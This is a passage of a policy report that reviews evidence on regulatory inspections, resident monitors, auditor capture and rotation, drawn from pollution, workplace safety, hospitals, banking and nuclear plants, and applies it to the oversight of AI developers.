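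The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act severely against them. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed conduct mainly where plants had reason to fear the consequences.

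The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system just when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay mattered. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after one of their plants had a back-check, which hints that back-checks mattered too, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can take the money without reporting more accurately, and if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will keep winning them work. If an AI developer paid its auditors through a central fund but still chose them, this experiment would not be evidence that the change would work.

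The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. Between 26% and 36% of plants filed no report in a given year, with no significant difference between the two groups, and the pollution data suggest that these included especially dirty plants.

### Why extra visits found few serious violators

The regulator also sends its own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested whether more inspections would help. They took 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment, and doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen half. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. In the year before the study, the average plant had been inspected about 1.2 times.

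The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that 59.5% of readings were within the limits at plants with no extra treatment. Extra inspections alone raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points and barely changed average pollution, and neither effect was statistically significant. A letter reminding plants of their obligations did no better. The regulator did not treat the extra visits as less important. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment, and they responded to similar findings in the same way in both groups.

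Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. The regulator already had some idea which plants were dirty. The researchers estimate that half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

Choosing which plants to visit can make a large difference. Suppose that 10 plants out of 100 are serious violators and the regulator can make 20 visits. If it picks plants at random, it will find two of the ten on average. If complaints and past readings let it narrow the list to 25 plants that include eight of the ten, the same 20 visits will find about six. The extra visits in Gujarat were also added to a programme that already concentrated on the worst plants, so they mostly reached plants with little to find, or with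 violations too mild for the regulator to punish.

The researchers built a model of the regulator, estimated using data from the experiment, to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. In their simulations, visits to plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of visits to randomly chosen plants. This figure is weaker evidence than the experimental results, because the model assumes that the regulator sends inspectors wherever they will reduce pollution most. A regulator captured by industry could instead use its discretion to avoid inspecting plants it favours. Although the regulator chose plants better than random selection would, it still had poor information about pollution, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

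An inspection also has limited value if little happens afterwards. In the group without extra inspections, the regulator left the plant alone in 83% of the decisions it made after an inspection or a response from the plant. The supplement includes the file of one plant where the regulator did more. Inspectors came on 5 September 2008, and the regulator ordered the plant to close on 12 January 2009, more than four months later. The plant installed new equipment within 16 days. Two further inspections produced no recorded response, but after a second closure order in May the plant changed its production process within eight days. The closure orders prompted these changes, so extra inspections would have helped this plant's neighbours only if they had brought such orders sooner.

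None of this contradicts the theoretical case for random timing, because an inspector can choose the dirtiest plant and still arrive without warning. There are too few AI developers for the choice of firm to matter much, so the equivalent choice is which team, model or commitment to examine inside each one. A resident monitor who knew that a team was behind schedule could tell a visiting inspector to look there, which might help more than several extra visits to teams chosen at random.

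### What a random visit did in California

California's workplace safety agency selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. The study covered 1996 to 2006 and counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, which are insurance claims for injuries at work, so the results didn't depend on what inspectors chose to record.

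Injuries fell by 9.5% after a random inspection and the cost of claims fell by 26%, according to a US Department of Labor review of the study. The average cost per injury therefore fell by about 18%, which suggests that the inspections did more than prevent minor injuries. The researchers found no change in employment, payroll, sales, creditworthiness or the firms' chances of survival.

Despite its title, the study is not quite a clean experiment. The agency picked workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip inspections, and the comparison group may include firms that the agency selected but never visited. For these reasons the US Department of Labor classes the design as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as "moderate", although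 injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

One visit thus seems to have achieved more in California than doubling the number of visits did in Gujarat. This may be because the Californian comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, while the average plant in Gujarat already had more than one a year, and a first visit may matter more than a second. The firms' incentives may also have differed. A plant saves money by running its filters less, but few employers want accidents, so an inspector who points out an unguarded machine may be telling them something useful. Neither study tested these explanations. If incentives explain the difference, outside visits could help AI developers more with lapses they have not noticed than with shortcuts they have chosen to take.

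### From factories to AI developers

None of the three studies involved resident monitors. The Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and the researchers made new assignments each year, so the auditors had little time to form close relationships there. The results therefore cannot show whether someone on site every day would have caught more, or whether an honest auditor would have stayed honest after years at the same plant.

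The conflict of interest is the feature that applies most directly to AI. A developer that chooses and pays its own outside assessors gives them the same reason to be lenient, and stationing them on site does not remove it. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists wherever firms hire their own auditors. They allow that auditors in a market with only a few firms have more reputation to lose, but point out that this has not reliably kept reporting honest in the United States.

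Random assignment would be harder to use with AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only three organisations can assess the most capable models, a developer still has a one-in-three chance of drawing the most lenient. A new assessor may also need months to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for financial audits, where learning a client's books takes time. But longer assignments make collusion easier.

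A back-check requires something that can be measured again. Ten days after an audit in Gujarat, a back-checker could still test the same chimney against the same limit of 150 milligrams. An outsider could back-check some AI commitments, for example by rerunning a safety test on a stored copy of the model, but could not back-check an unmonitored training run that left no logs. Two honest experts may also disagree about whether a developer's case for releasing a model is convincing, and paying an assessor to match a second opinion there would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

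Harms were also easier to count in these studies, because pollution is continuous and injuries are common enough to compare across 818 workplaces. AI developers are few, and the worst accidents they promise to prevent are rare. A similar experiment could still count smaller failures, such as late tests and missing logs, and it could take place inside a single company. An outside body could tell a randomly chosen half of the company's teams that it would repeat a fifth of their safety checks, and then examine every team's records at the end of the year.

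## Observational studies of inspection timing and inspector familiarity

The experiments in Gujarat and California measured the average effect of inspections. They did not measure what firms do on days when nobody is checking, or what happens to inspectors' judgement after years at the same site. To study these questions, researchers have had to use data that regulators and firms produce in their routine work. Because these data do not come from experiments, most of the findings have a plausible rival explanation, and their value depends on how well the researchers could rule it out.

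### Conduct on unwatched days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. Staff have to collect the filters by hand and send them to a laboratory, which costs about $41,000 a year for a monitor that runs every day and $21,000 for one that runs every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites run one day in six, and it publishes the next year's dates in advance.

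Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. The satellite passes over each morning and measures how much sunlight particles in the air block. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

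The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county's readings for the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. If ground-level pollution followed the satellite measure, a 7% gap would lead the monitor to record about 14.6 micrograms in a month whose true average was 15.5, so a month above the limit would appear to be below it.

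Something else that varies on a six-day cycle could also explain the gap, so Zou tested for this in several ways. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but had no legal limits attached. Around 490 sites that the authorities eventually retired, the gap was about 2.1% while the sites were operating and closed once they stopped. It closed because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored, which suggests that polluters had been reducing pollution on those days and not simply moving it to other days. Together these tests make another cause unlikely.

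It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises counties, not individual factories, for exceeding the particle limits. Local governments see last month's readings, which factories usually don't, and can issue air-quality warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. He estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 warnings. He thinks local governments may also have coordinated cuts by industry, but he could not observe that directly.

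Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product plants. These plants use only about 60% of their capacity, so they can easily move work between days, while a coal plant that runs around the clock cannot. An AI developer could likewise delay a risky training run until inspectors had left, but it could hardly rebuild its access controls for just a week. Announced visits are therefore least reliable for checking activities that are easy to reschedule.

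More frequent monitoring reduced the problem. At sites that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be the natural remedy, but local officials would need to know them in advance to prepare the filters, and polluters might find out too. Zou prefers instruments that run continuously. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's introduction of real-time air monitors, offers some support for this. It found that officials acted more often against local firms, chose their targets better, and reduced pollution overall.

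### While the inspector is in the building

Unannounced visits avoid the problem of a published calendar, but staff still know when inspectors are present. Hospitals provide a good test of this because the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits each one without warning every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week, according to the research organisation AcademyHealth.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during unannounced inspections with patients admitted at other times. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, their data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and included the three weeks before and after each inspection. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days,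 compared with 7.21% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 550 admissions. The difference was largest in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 percentage points after adjustment for differences between patients, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.74.

Hospitals might have got this result by admitting fewer patients during inspections or by turning away the sickest. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of stays, which makes the first explanation unlikely and provides no evidence for the second.

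No one yet knows what the staff did differently. Jena, who is also a hospital doctor, called a visit "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), and said the distraction could easily have made care worse. The numbers of preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests did not change. An outside expert quoted in The Rheumatologist asked whether hospitals had made a concerted effort to follow safe practices or something else was going on.

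If the explanation is extra care, then even a surprise visitor who watches people work will see them at their best. Healthcare Dive reported that year-round vigilance in large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths. But the study measured a week that comes at most once every year and a half, so it can't show whether a resident monitor would keep standards high all year. Staff who saw an inspector every day might stay careful, or they might stop noticing.

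Observers on fishing boats are closer to resident monitors because they stay aboard for a whole trip, but many trips have no observer. *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* distinguishes two ways their records can be misleading. Crews may fish differently when an observer is aboard, or the programme may place observers on an unrepresentative part of the fleet. Both are hard to detect because nobody independent records the other trips, so the study tested how reliably published statistical methods can find such an effect. A resident monitor who sits with one team at an AI developer would have the same problem, because the monitor's records might be accurate for that team but unrepresentative of the others.

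### After the inspectors leave

Banks are useful for studying what happens after an inspection, because they record every loan. In 2012 and 2013, inspectors examined the corporate loans of Portugal's eight largest banking groups to check whether the banks were admitting their losses. A bank can hide a loss by lending an insolvent company more money so that it can keep up its payments for a while. Economists call such companies zombie firms.

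Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, followed the banks for a year after each inspection. After the 2013 inspection, inspected banks became 3.7 percentage points less likely to give new credit to a zombie firm in any quarter, from a usual rate of about 18%. Zombie firms also became one to two percentage points more likely to default on an inspected bank, as one would expect if the bank had been keeping them in business.

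The supervisors had chosen the banks by size, so the main alternative explanation is that large banks were changing anyway. Bonfim and colleagues compared how inspected and uninspected banks treated the same firm, and how the same bank treated zombie firms and healthy ones. Before the inspection, lending to zombie firms had followed similar trends at inspected and uninspected banks. When the researchers compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones, the fall was slightly larger, at nearly five points, so size does not seem to explain the result.

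The 2012 inspection covered only construction, real estate and closely related businesses. Lending to zombie firms in construction and real estate fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the same banks did not detectably change their lending to zombie firms in hotels and catering. If fear of the next inspection had made the banks more careful in general, that lending should have fallen too. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that the banks changed because the inspectors made them recognise losses, which removed the reason for hiding them. Across the two inspections, the banks had to set aside almost €2 billion more against bad loans.

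This result gives little reason to hope that checking one commitment will make a developer keep the others. A review of an AI company's testing might not improve its security at all. But the inspectors did affect loans they had not read. They used a sample to estimate the losses in the whole portfolio, then made the banks set aside money for all of those losses. Similarly, a reviewer who found a fault in five of a developer's 40 safety tests could achieve much more if the developer then had to look for the same fault in the other 35.

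The inspections were also unusually large. They took 347 people a total of 153,000 hours, or about eleven working weeks each, and the inspectors could question the borrowers as well as the banks. They are therefore not evidence that a brief annual review would have a similar effect. The researchers also did not follow the banks for long enough to learn whether the effect lasted beyond a year. After the 2012 inspection, uninspected banks may have taken on some of the zombie firms that the inspected banks dropped.

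In the opposite case, supervision almost stopped. In 1983, the body that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly financed homes) in the southern United States moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, leaving only two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders in five states. Inspections by a separate staff of examiners also fell by 28%, and many of the remaining inspections lasted less than a day.

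Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered lenders in these states with similar lenders elsewhere under the same rules. By the end of 1985, the lenders that had lost their supervisors increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of assets relative to the others. They also grew 15–21% faster on average. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, using what they call a naive calculation, that this led to about 24 extra failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

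The lenders' own figures did not reveal the problem. Their reported capital, the cushion that protects a lender against losses, rose slightly as a share of assets, which made them look safer. But it rose because they made more use of accounting devices such as deferred losses and goodwill. Without these, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to lenders elsewhere.

Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil, so an oil boom is the most plausible rival explanation for the increase in risk-taking. To test it, Kandrac and Schlusche compared lenders in Arkansas, which had lost its supervisors, with lenders in neighbouring Missouri, which had kept them. Neither state produced much oil, yet the Arkansas lenders still took more risk. They also looked at similar commercial banks in the affected states, which faced the same local economy but had a different supervisor,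 and found no increase in risk. This is strong evidence that the loss of supervision was the cause, but it doesn't show that resident monitors do better than visitors, because the supervisors who left had also worked by visiting.

### Whether inspectors see less as they get to know a site

At the start of 1986, the savings and loan regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other parts of the country for six weeks to inspect lenders. For many lenders, these were the first thorough inspections in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous year, staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice, and the growth in extra risk stopped.

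The newcomers had none of what Kandrac and Schlusche call soft information, such as an impression of which managers could be trusted. Strangers can therefore find and stop serious breaches, at least where there are plenty to find. Kandrac and Schlusche think the newcomers might have achieved more if they had known the lenders. But the newcomers replaced almost nobody, so their success does not show that strangers do better than inspectors who know a firm well.

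A direct test has to compare inspectors who know a site with others who don't. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) made this comparison using nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit, which fits the findings from Gujarat. Fewer violations on a return visit could mean that the factory had corrected what the auditor found the first time, so the count alone doesn't show that familiar auditors were more lenient.

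Later outcomes are a better test, because an inspector's leniency can't alter them. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah compared inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration with later product recalls and found a higher risk of recalls when the investigator had inspected the same plant before. If the plants had improved between visits, recalls should have become less likely. The same pattern could also appear if the agency tended to send the same investigator back to its most difficult plants.

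Replacing a whole agency is a more drastic way to end old relationships. After the financial crisis, the United States abolished the agency that supervised savings institutions and transferred its banks to other supervisors. Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that the transferred banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, mostly at banks with plenty of capital, even though supervision became stricter. These changes can't be attributed to ending old relationships alone, because the new supervisors also brought their own methods and standards. The old agency may have been lenient even towards banks it had just begun to supervise.

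Familiarity may not be necessary for capture. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, examines the private firms that operate air-pollution monitors in Chinese cities. These firms do not work in their home cities, and their assignments are unrelated to the cities' earlier economic or environmental record, so an old friendship is unlikely to influence them. But a city can buy other services from the firm that operates its monitors. After the system began, cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion gave more of this business to their assigned firms, while those with leaders aged 58 or older did not. Air pollution showed a clear drop around the time such a contract was signed.

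On its own, a drop like that could mean either cleaner air or more favourable readings. The difference between younger and older leaders is harder to explain innocently, since a city's need for services should not depend on whether its leader can still be promoted. For an AI developer, the comparable risk is an evaluator who is new to the company but hopes to sell it consulting or testing. Assigning a new evaluator every year would not remove that hope, and might give the developer more evaluators to offer work to. Banning evaluators from doing other business with the developer would address the problem directly.

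### What rotation and teams can repair

The evidence that gaps in monitoring encourage lapses is stronger than the evidence that familiarity makes inspectors less effective. The studies by Zou and by Kandrac and Schlusche each compared places that differed in little except the monitoring. Studies of familiarity must account for changes at the site between visits and for the fact that inspectors often return for a reason. The two problems therefore can't be assumed to be equal and cancel out. But a resident monitor closes the gaps by spending a long time with the same people, and the studies of factories and plants found that inspectors reported or detected less under that condition.

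Rotation limits how long a relationship can last and gives each monitor a successor who may discover what the last one left out. Its main drawback is lost knowledge. In the earlier worked example, a resident had a 5% chance each day of detecting a 20-day breach, or 64% in all. Suppose a newcomer has only a 2% chance each day for the first three months, or 33% in all. With a new resident every year, the average chance of detection is about 56%. A permanent resident with a 30% risk of capture detects and reports the breach 45% of the time, so yearly rotation does better if it brings the risk of capture below about 20%. With a new resident every six months, the average chance of detection falls to 49%, and rotation does better only if the risk of capture is below about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why very frequent rotation could make breaches less likely to be detected and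 reported at a company whose systems take months to learn.

Rotation can also create the kind of gap it is meant to close. Kandrac and Schlusche cite earlier research in which banks with lenient supervisors delayed corrections until stricter supervisors arrived. A developer that knew the rotation dates and which monitors were strict could similarly schedule its riskier work for when a lenient monitor was posted. Common written standards would reduce the differences between monitors, and overlapping postings would prevent a new monitor from working alone while still learning the job.

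A monitoring body can send inspectors in teams without requiring any of them to leave. In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen studied inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico and found that larger teams imposed heavier sanctions. Two inspectors may notice more than one, and each may also find it harder to be lenient in front of a colleague. An AI monitoring body would want to know which of these effects mattered, because an automated search of the logs could help an inspector notice more but could not replace the presence of a colleague.

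A second monitor adds little if both tend to fail together. A junior monitor who always defers to the senior one gives no extra protection against problems going unreported. Two resident monitors may not do much better if they share an office and have lunch with the same engineers, or if both hope for jobs at the developer.

The Portuguese inspections combined people with different ties to the banks. The Bank of Portugal, the usual supervisor, supplied 58 of the inspectors, and the other 289 were external auditors. The International Monetary Fund and European institutions also took part in the wider effort. Bonfim and colleagues had no comparison group of banks inspected by the usual supervisor alone, so they could not measure the effect of combining the two groups. An AI monitoring body could copy this arrangement by keeping a resident monitor at the developer and regularly sending in outsiders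 who choose for themselves what to re-examine. The outsiders might discover things the resident had stopped noticing.

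## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants, large banks and aircraft factories

Three American industries have decades of experience with inspectors who work close to the firms they check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted inspectors at power reactors since 1978. Federal examiners work full time on the largest banks. In aircraft manufacturing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the checking, and sent more of its own inspectors into the factories only after a panel blew out of a nearly new airliner in January 2024.

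Official inquiries have examined a major failure in each system. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, inspectors saw warning signs but did not recognise them as such. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners recognised the problems but acted too slowly. At Boeing, no outside inspector saw the fault. These cases show how close monitoring can fail, but they are not a measure of how often it fails, because accidents that inspectors prevent rarely lead to an inquiry.

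| | Nuclear plants | Large banks | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The NRC | The Federal Reserve and other federal supervisors | Boeing, for staff who act on the FAA's behalf; the FAA, for its own inspectors |
| Number | At least two per site, about 150 in all | In 2014, 15–20 Federal Reserve staff for each of the eight largest | About 1,500 Boeing staff around 2019; in 2024 the FAA planned to go from about two dozen factory inspectors to 55 |
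| Longest stay | Seven years until 2025, now ten | Typically about five years for a lead examiner | No comparable limit for Boeing staff |
| Strongest power | The agency can shut a plant down | Supervisors can restrict a bank's business | The FAA can withhold certificates and cap production |

### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

Before the resident programme, inspectors travelled to nuclear plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for visits and evaluating them, according to *Is It Working*, a review of the programme's early years. In 1974 federal regulators began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved near the plants and covered four reactor sites between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied the results in 1977, approved the programme and started it at 20 sites. The launch came a year before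 the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so it was not a reaction to the accident.

Residents are NRC employees. The NRC wanted them to know the condition of a plant better than a visitor could, verify independently what its staff and equipment were doing, and respond faster to accidents. They read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, look through the plant's own reports of problems, and hear safety complaints from its workers. According to a description published by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, they start each day in the control room, attend the meeting where managers plan the day's work, and report to the regional office. They can't order a shutdown on their own. They raise problems with the plant and with NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action.

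The NRC has several rules against capture, and an AI monitoring body could copy nearly all of them. The NRC discourages residents from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. Residents also inspect other sites for comparison with their own. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers residents at certain nuclear fuel facilities, requires at least one week a year at another site. It also requires at least 50 hours a year of inspection at night, at weekends or on holidays, without a regular pattern. A new resident normally overlaps with the old one for about three months, and former residents should not normally return to the same facility.

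The NRC has found it harder to limit how long residents stay. In 1997 it was already weighing objectivity against continuity, because the number of residents leaving had risen for four years running and residents' average experience had fallen (NRC, 1997). In September 2025 the agency's commissioners raised the long-standing limit at any one plant from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty filling the posts, not to any finding that capture takes longer than seven years. An AI monitoring body would probably have the same problem, since people with the right skills are scarce and the developers pay them well.

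The programme's successes are less well documented than its failures. An NRC employee quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) said that inspectors had found things the plants had missed, some of them significant for safety. In 2010 the NRC found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was not properly prepared for a severe flood, and the operator strengthened its defences. When the Missouri River rose around the plant in June 2011, the reactor was not harmed. This was a success for the NRC's whole inspection programme, which uses visiting specialists as well as residents, so it doesn't show how much the residents added.

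### Davis-Besse: seeing without recognising

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining that was not designed to hold back the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, even though the plant had resident inspectors.

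The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid. It was leaking through cracks in tubes that pass through the lid, and where it collected on hot steel it could corrode several inches a year. The hole itself lay under a crust of dried acid that the residents had no practical way to look beneath while the reactor was running. But there were many signs of a leak, and the NRC knew of them:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. The company repaired a valve in 1999, but the rate stayed at 0.15 to 0.25.
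- The company had seldom needed to clean acid off the building's air coolers before 1998. It then cleaned them 28 times in less than three years.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Between 1998 and 2002, acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected particles of rust.
- In 2000 a company official, by his own account, showed one of the residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid.

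The first two steps of the detection chain therefore mostly worked, but recognition failed. The resident did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time. He did not know what the rust might mean, and he assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The other resident said he would have assumed the same. The company later recorded the cleaning as complete, although the lid had not been fully cleaned.

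More days on site would not have helped. A resident who does not know what rust on a filter means will not know the next day either, and may become used to seeing it. Extra days therefore do not raise the chance of detecting the problem, unlike in the earlier worked example. At Davis-Besse, the company had made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance, and the NRC saw no reason to inspect further.

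The rule against leaks also gave false reassurance, because it allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. The company later calculated that the crack beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Any leakage through the reactor lid itself was forbidden, but nobody could tell from the total where the water was coming from. A resident who compared the readings with the one-gallon limit would have found the plant in compliance every day. An AI monitor who checks only whether a test score is below a developer's threshold could make the same mistake.

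Some specialists at the NRC might have recognised the signs that the residents observed. The agency had known about this kind of corrosion since at least 1979, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says that some staff knew of tests in which acid ate away about four inches of steel a year. But information did not pass between these specialists and the inspectors at the plant. The regional inspector who watched the company examine the lid in 2000 had never heard of the agency's warnings about boric acid, although the NRC issued only about six such notices a year on all subjects. His supervisor did not know about the clogged filters.

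The NRC had also made it harder for inspectors to pass on such reports. From the spring of 2000, inspection reports could discuss only more than minor problems, so inspectors stopped including the leak because its rate was within the limit. The NRC had rated the company a good performer, so NRC managers asked fewer questions about the plant and sent their spare inspectors elsewhere. GAO doubts that better reporting alone would have been enough, since NRC officials said they would have acted only on signs they considered significant.

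In early 2001 a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar tubes. The NRC and the industry ranked the country's 69 reactors of this type by how likely they were to have the same problem, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to examine their lids by the end of the year. This comparison between plants, rather than anyone's daily presence at Davis-Besse, led to the examination that uncovered the hole. Luck also played a part, because a cracked tube tipped sideways while workers were repairing it, and they looked to see why.

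Davis-Besse's owner had asked to postpone the examination until the spring of 2002, when it planned to shut down the plant anyway. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer already had cracked tubes and leaks, and a manager at Davis-Besse agreed that it probably did too. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by December 2001, but then decided it needed more direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get without closing the plant. It accepted a shutdown in mid-February instead. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had no specific guidance for such cases and had barely documented its reasoning.

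A regulator could face the same problem with an AI developer. If a pause requires proof of danger, but the tests that could provide it can only be done during a pause, the developer can continue indefinitely. One solution is to set in advance how much suspicion justifies a pause, and then require the developer to prove that it can safely continue.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC responded to Davis-Besse by training its inspectors in acid corrosion and requiring closer examination of reactor lids. Since 2025, a law and an order from President Trump have pushed it towards lighter inspection. In March 2026 its commissioners approved changes that, together with others made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor plant had been due about 2,012 hours a year,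 so a 38% cut would leave about 1,250.

The NRC is keeping at least two residents at every plant. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) treats this as a fixed assumption because daily observation helps detect problems early. Much of the reduction is in the work of visiting specialists, a little of which residents will take over. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the agency also dropped five of the residents' own inspection procedures and moved their most important parts into other procedures. It chose these five because residents had found few problems by using them.

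The case for the cuts is based on the industry's safety record. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency reactor shutdowns have fallen by about half. If inspectors rarely find anything in an area, their time may be better spent elsewhere, as it would have been in Gujarat. But plants achieved this record under heavier inspections, so it doesn't show how they would behave under lighter ones. A plant with good ratings can also have a serious defect. Davis-Besse had the best possible rating in every category from 2000 until workers found the hole.

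Two of the changes resemble decisions the NRC made shortly before Davis-Besse. In 2000 it stopped using a procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes, because inspectors rarely carried it out, and limited inspection reports to problems of more than minor significance. In 2026 it dropped procedures that had found little, and changed the test for what counts as more than minor so that inspectors will document fewer of the least serious findings. Plants must still correct every violation that inspectors identify, but nobody can later recognise a minor problem as part of a pattern if it was never written down. At least one member of staff formally objected to the new test, though the NRC has not published the objection.

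The NRC is also losing the people most likely to recognise an unusual sign. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately considered how all its changes together would affect safety and independent oversight. It is too early for evidence of the effects. Davis-Besse suggests that if the NRC kept its residents but cut its specialists, inspectors would still see signs of a problem but would be less likely to recognise what they meant.

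### Examiners inside the largest banks

Supervisors can monitor a bank continuously with or without staff stationed in its offices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, tends to station examiners permanently at the largest banks, while British supervisors tend not to. The Federal Reserve assigns a team to each of the biggest banking groups. These teams spend most of their time reading the reports that banks send them daily, weekly or monthly, and they can also demand internal documents and question staff. Federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their post.

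Unlike the NRC, which publishes its inspection reports, bank supervisors keep their ratings and most of their criticisms confidential. Confidentiality can prevent an alarming report from starting a bank run, but it also means that a bank with many unsolved problems suffers little damage to its reputation. Supervisors therefore have to impose nearly all of the penalty themselves, and outsiders can't easily see when they fail to.

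The New York Fed, the regional Federal Reserve bank that supervises much of Wall Street, moved towards continuous monitoring partly on the advice of David Beim, a finance professor and former banker. In 1997 he recommended continuous monitoring in place of a single year-end examination, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked him to investigate what its supervisors had missed and let him ask anyone anything. His report was meant to be internal and became public only through the official inquiry into the crisis.

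Beim's team found that what examiners knew was being lost inside their own organisation. Managers insisted on consensus, each layer of review weakened the findings, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some of the staff who handled relations with a bank used their position to protect it, according to the summary quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly. CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014) reports that one supervisor told the team he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Some interviewees blamed the deference on a lack of seniority, training and confidence. If they were right, rotation could make the problem worse by putting newcomers in front of experienced bankers.

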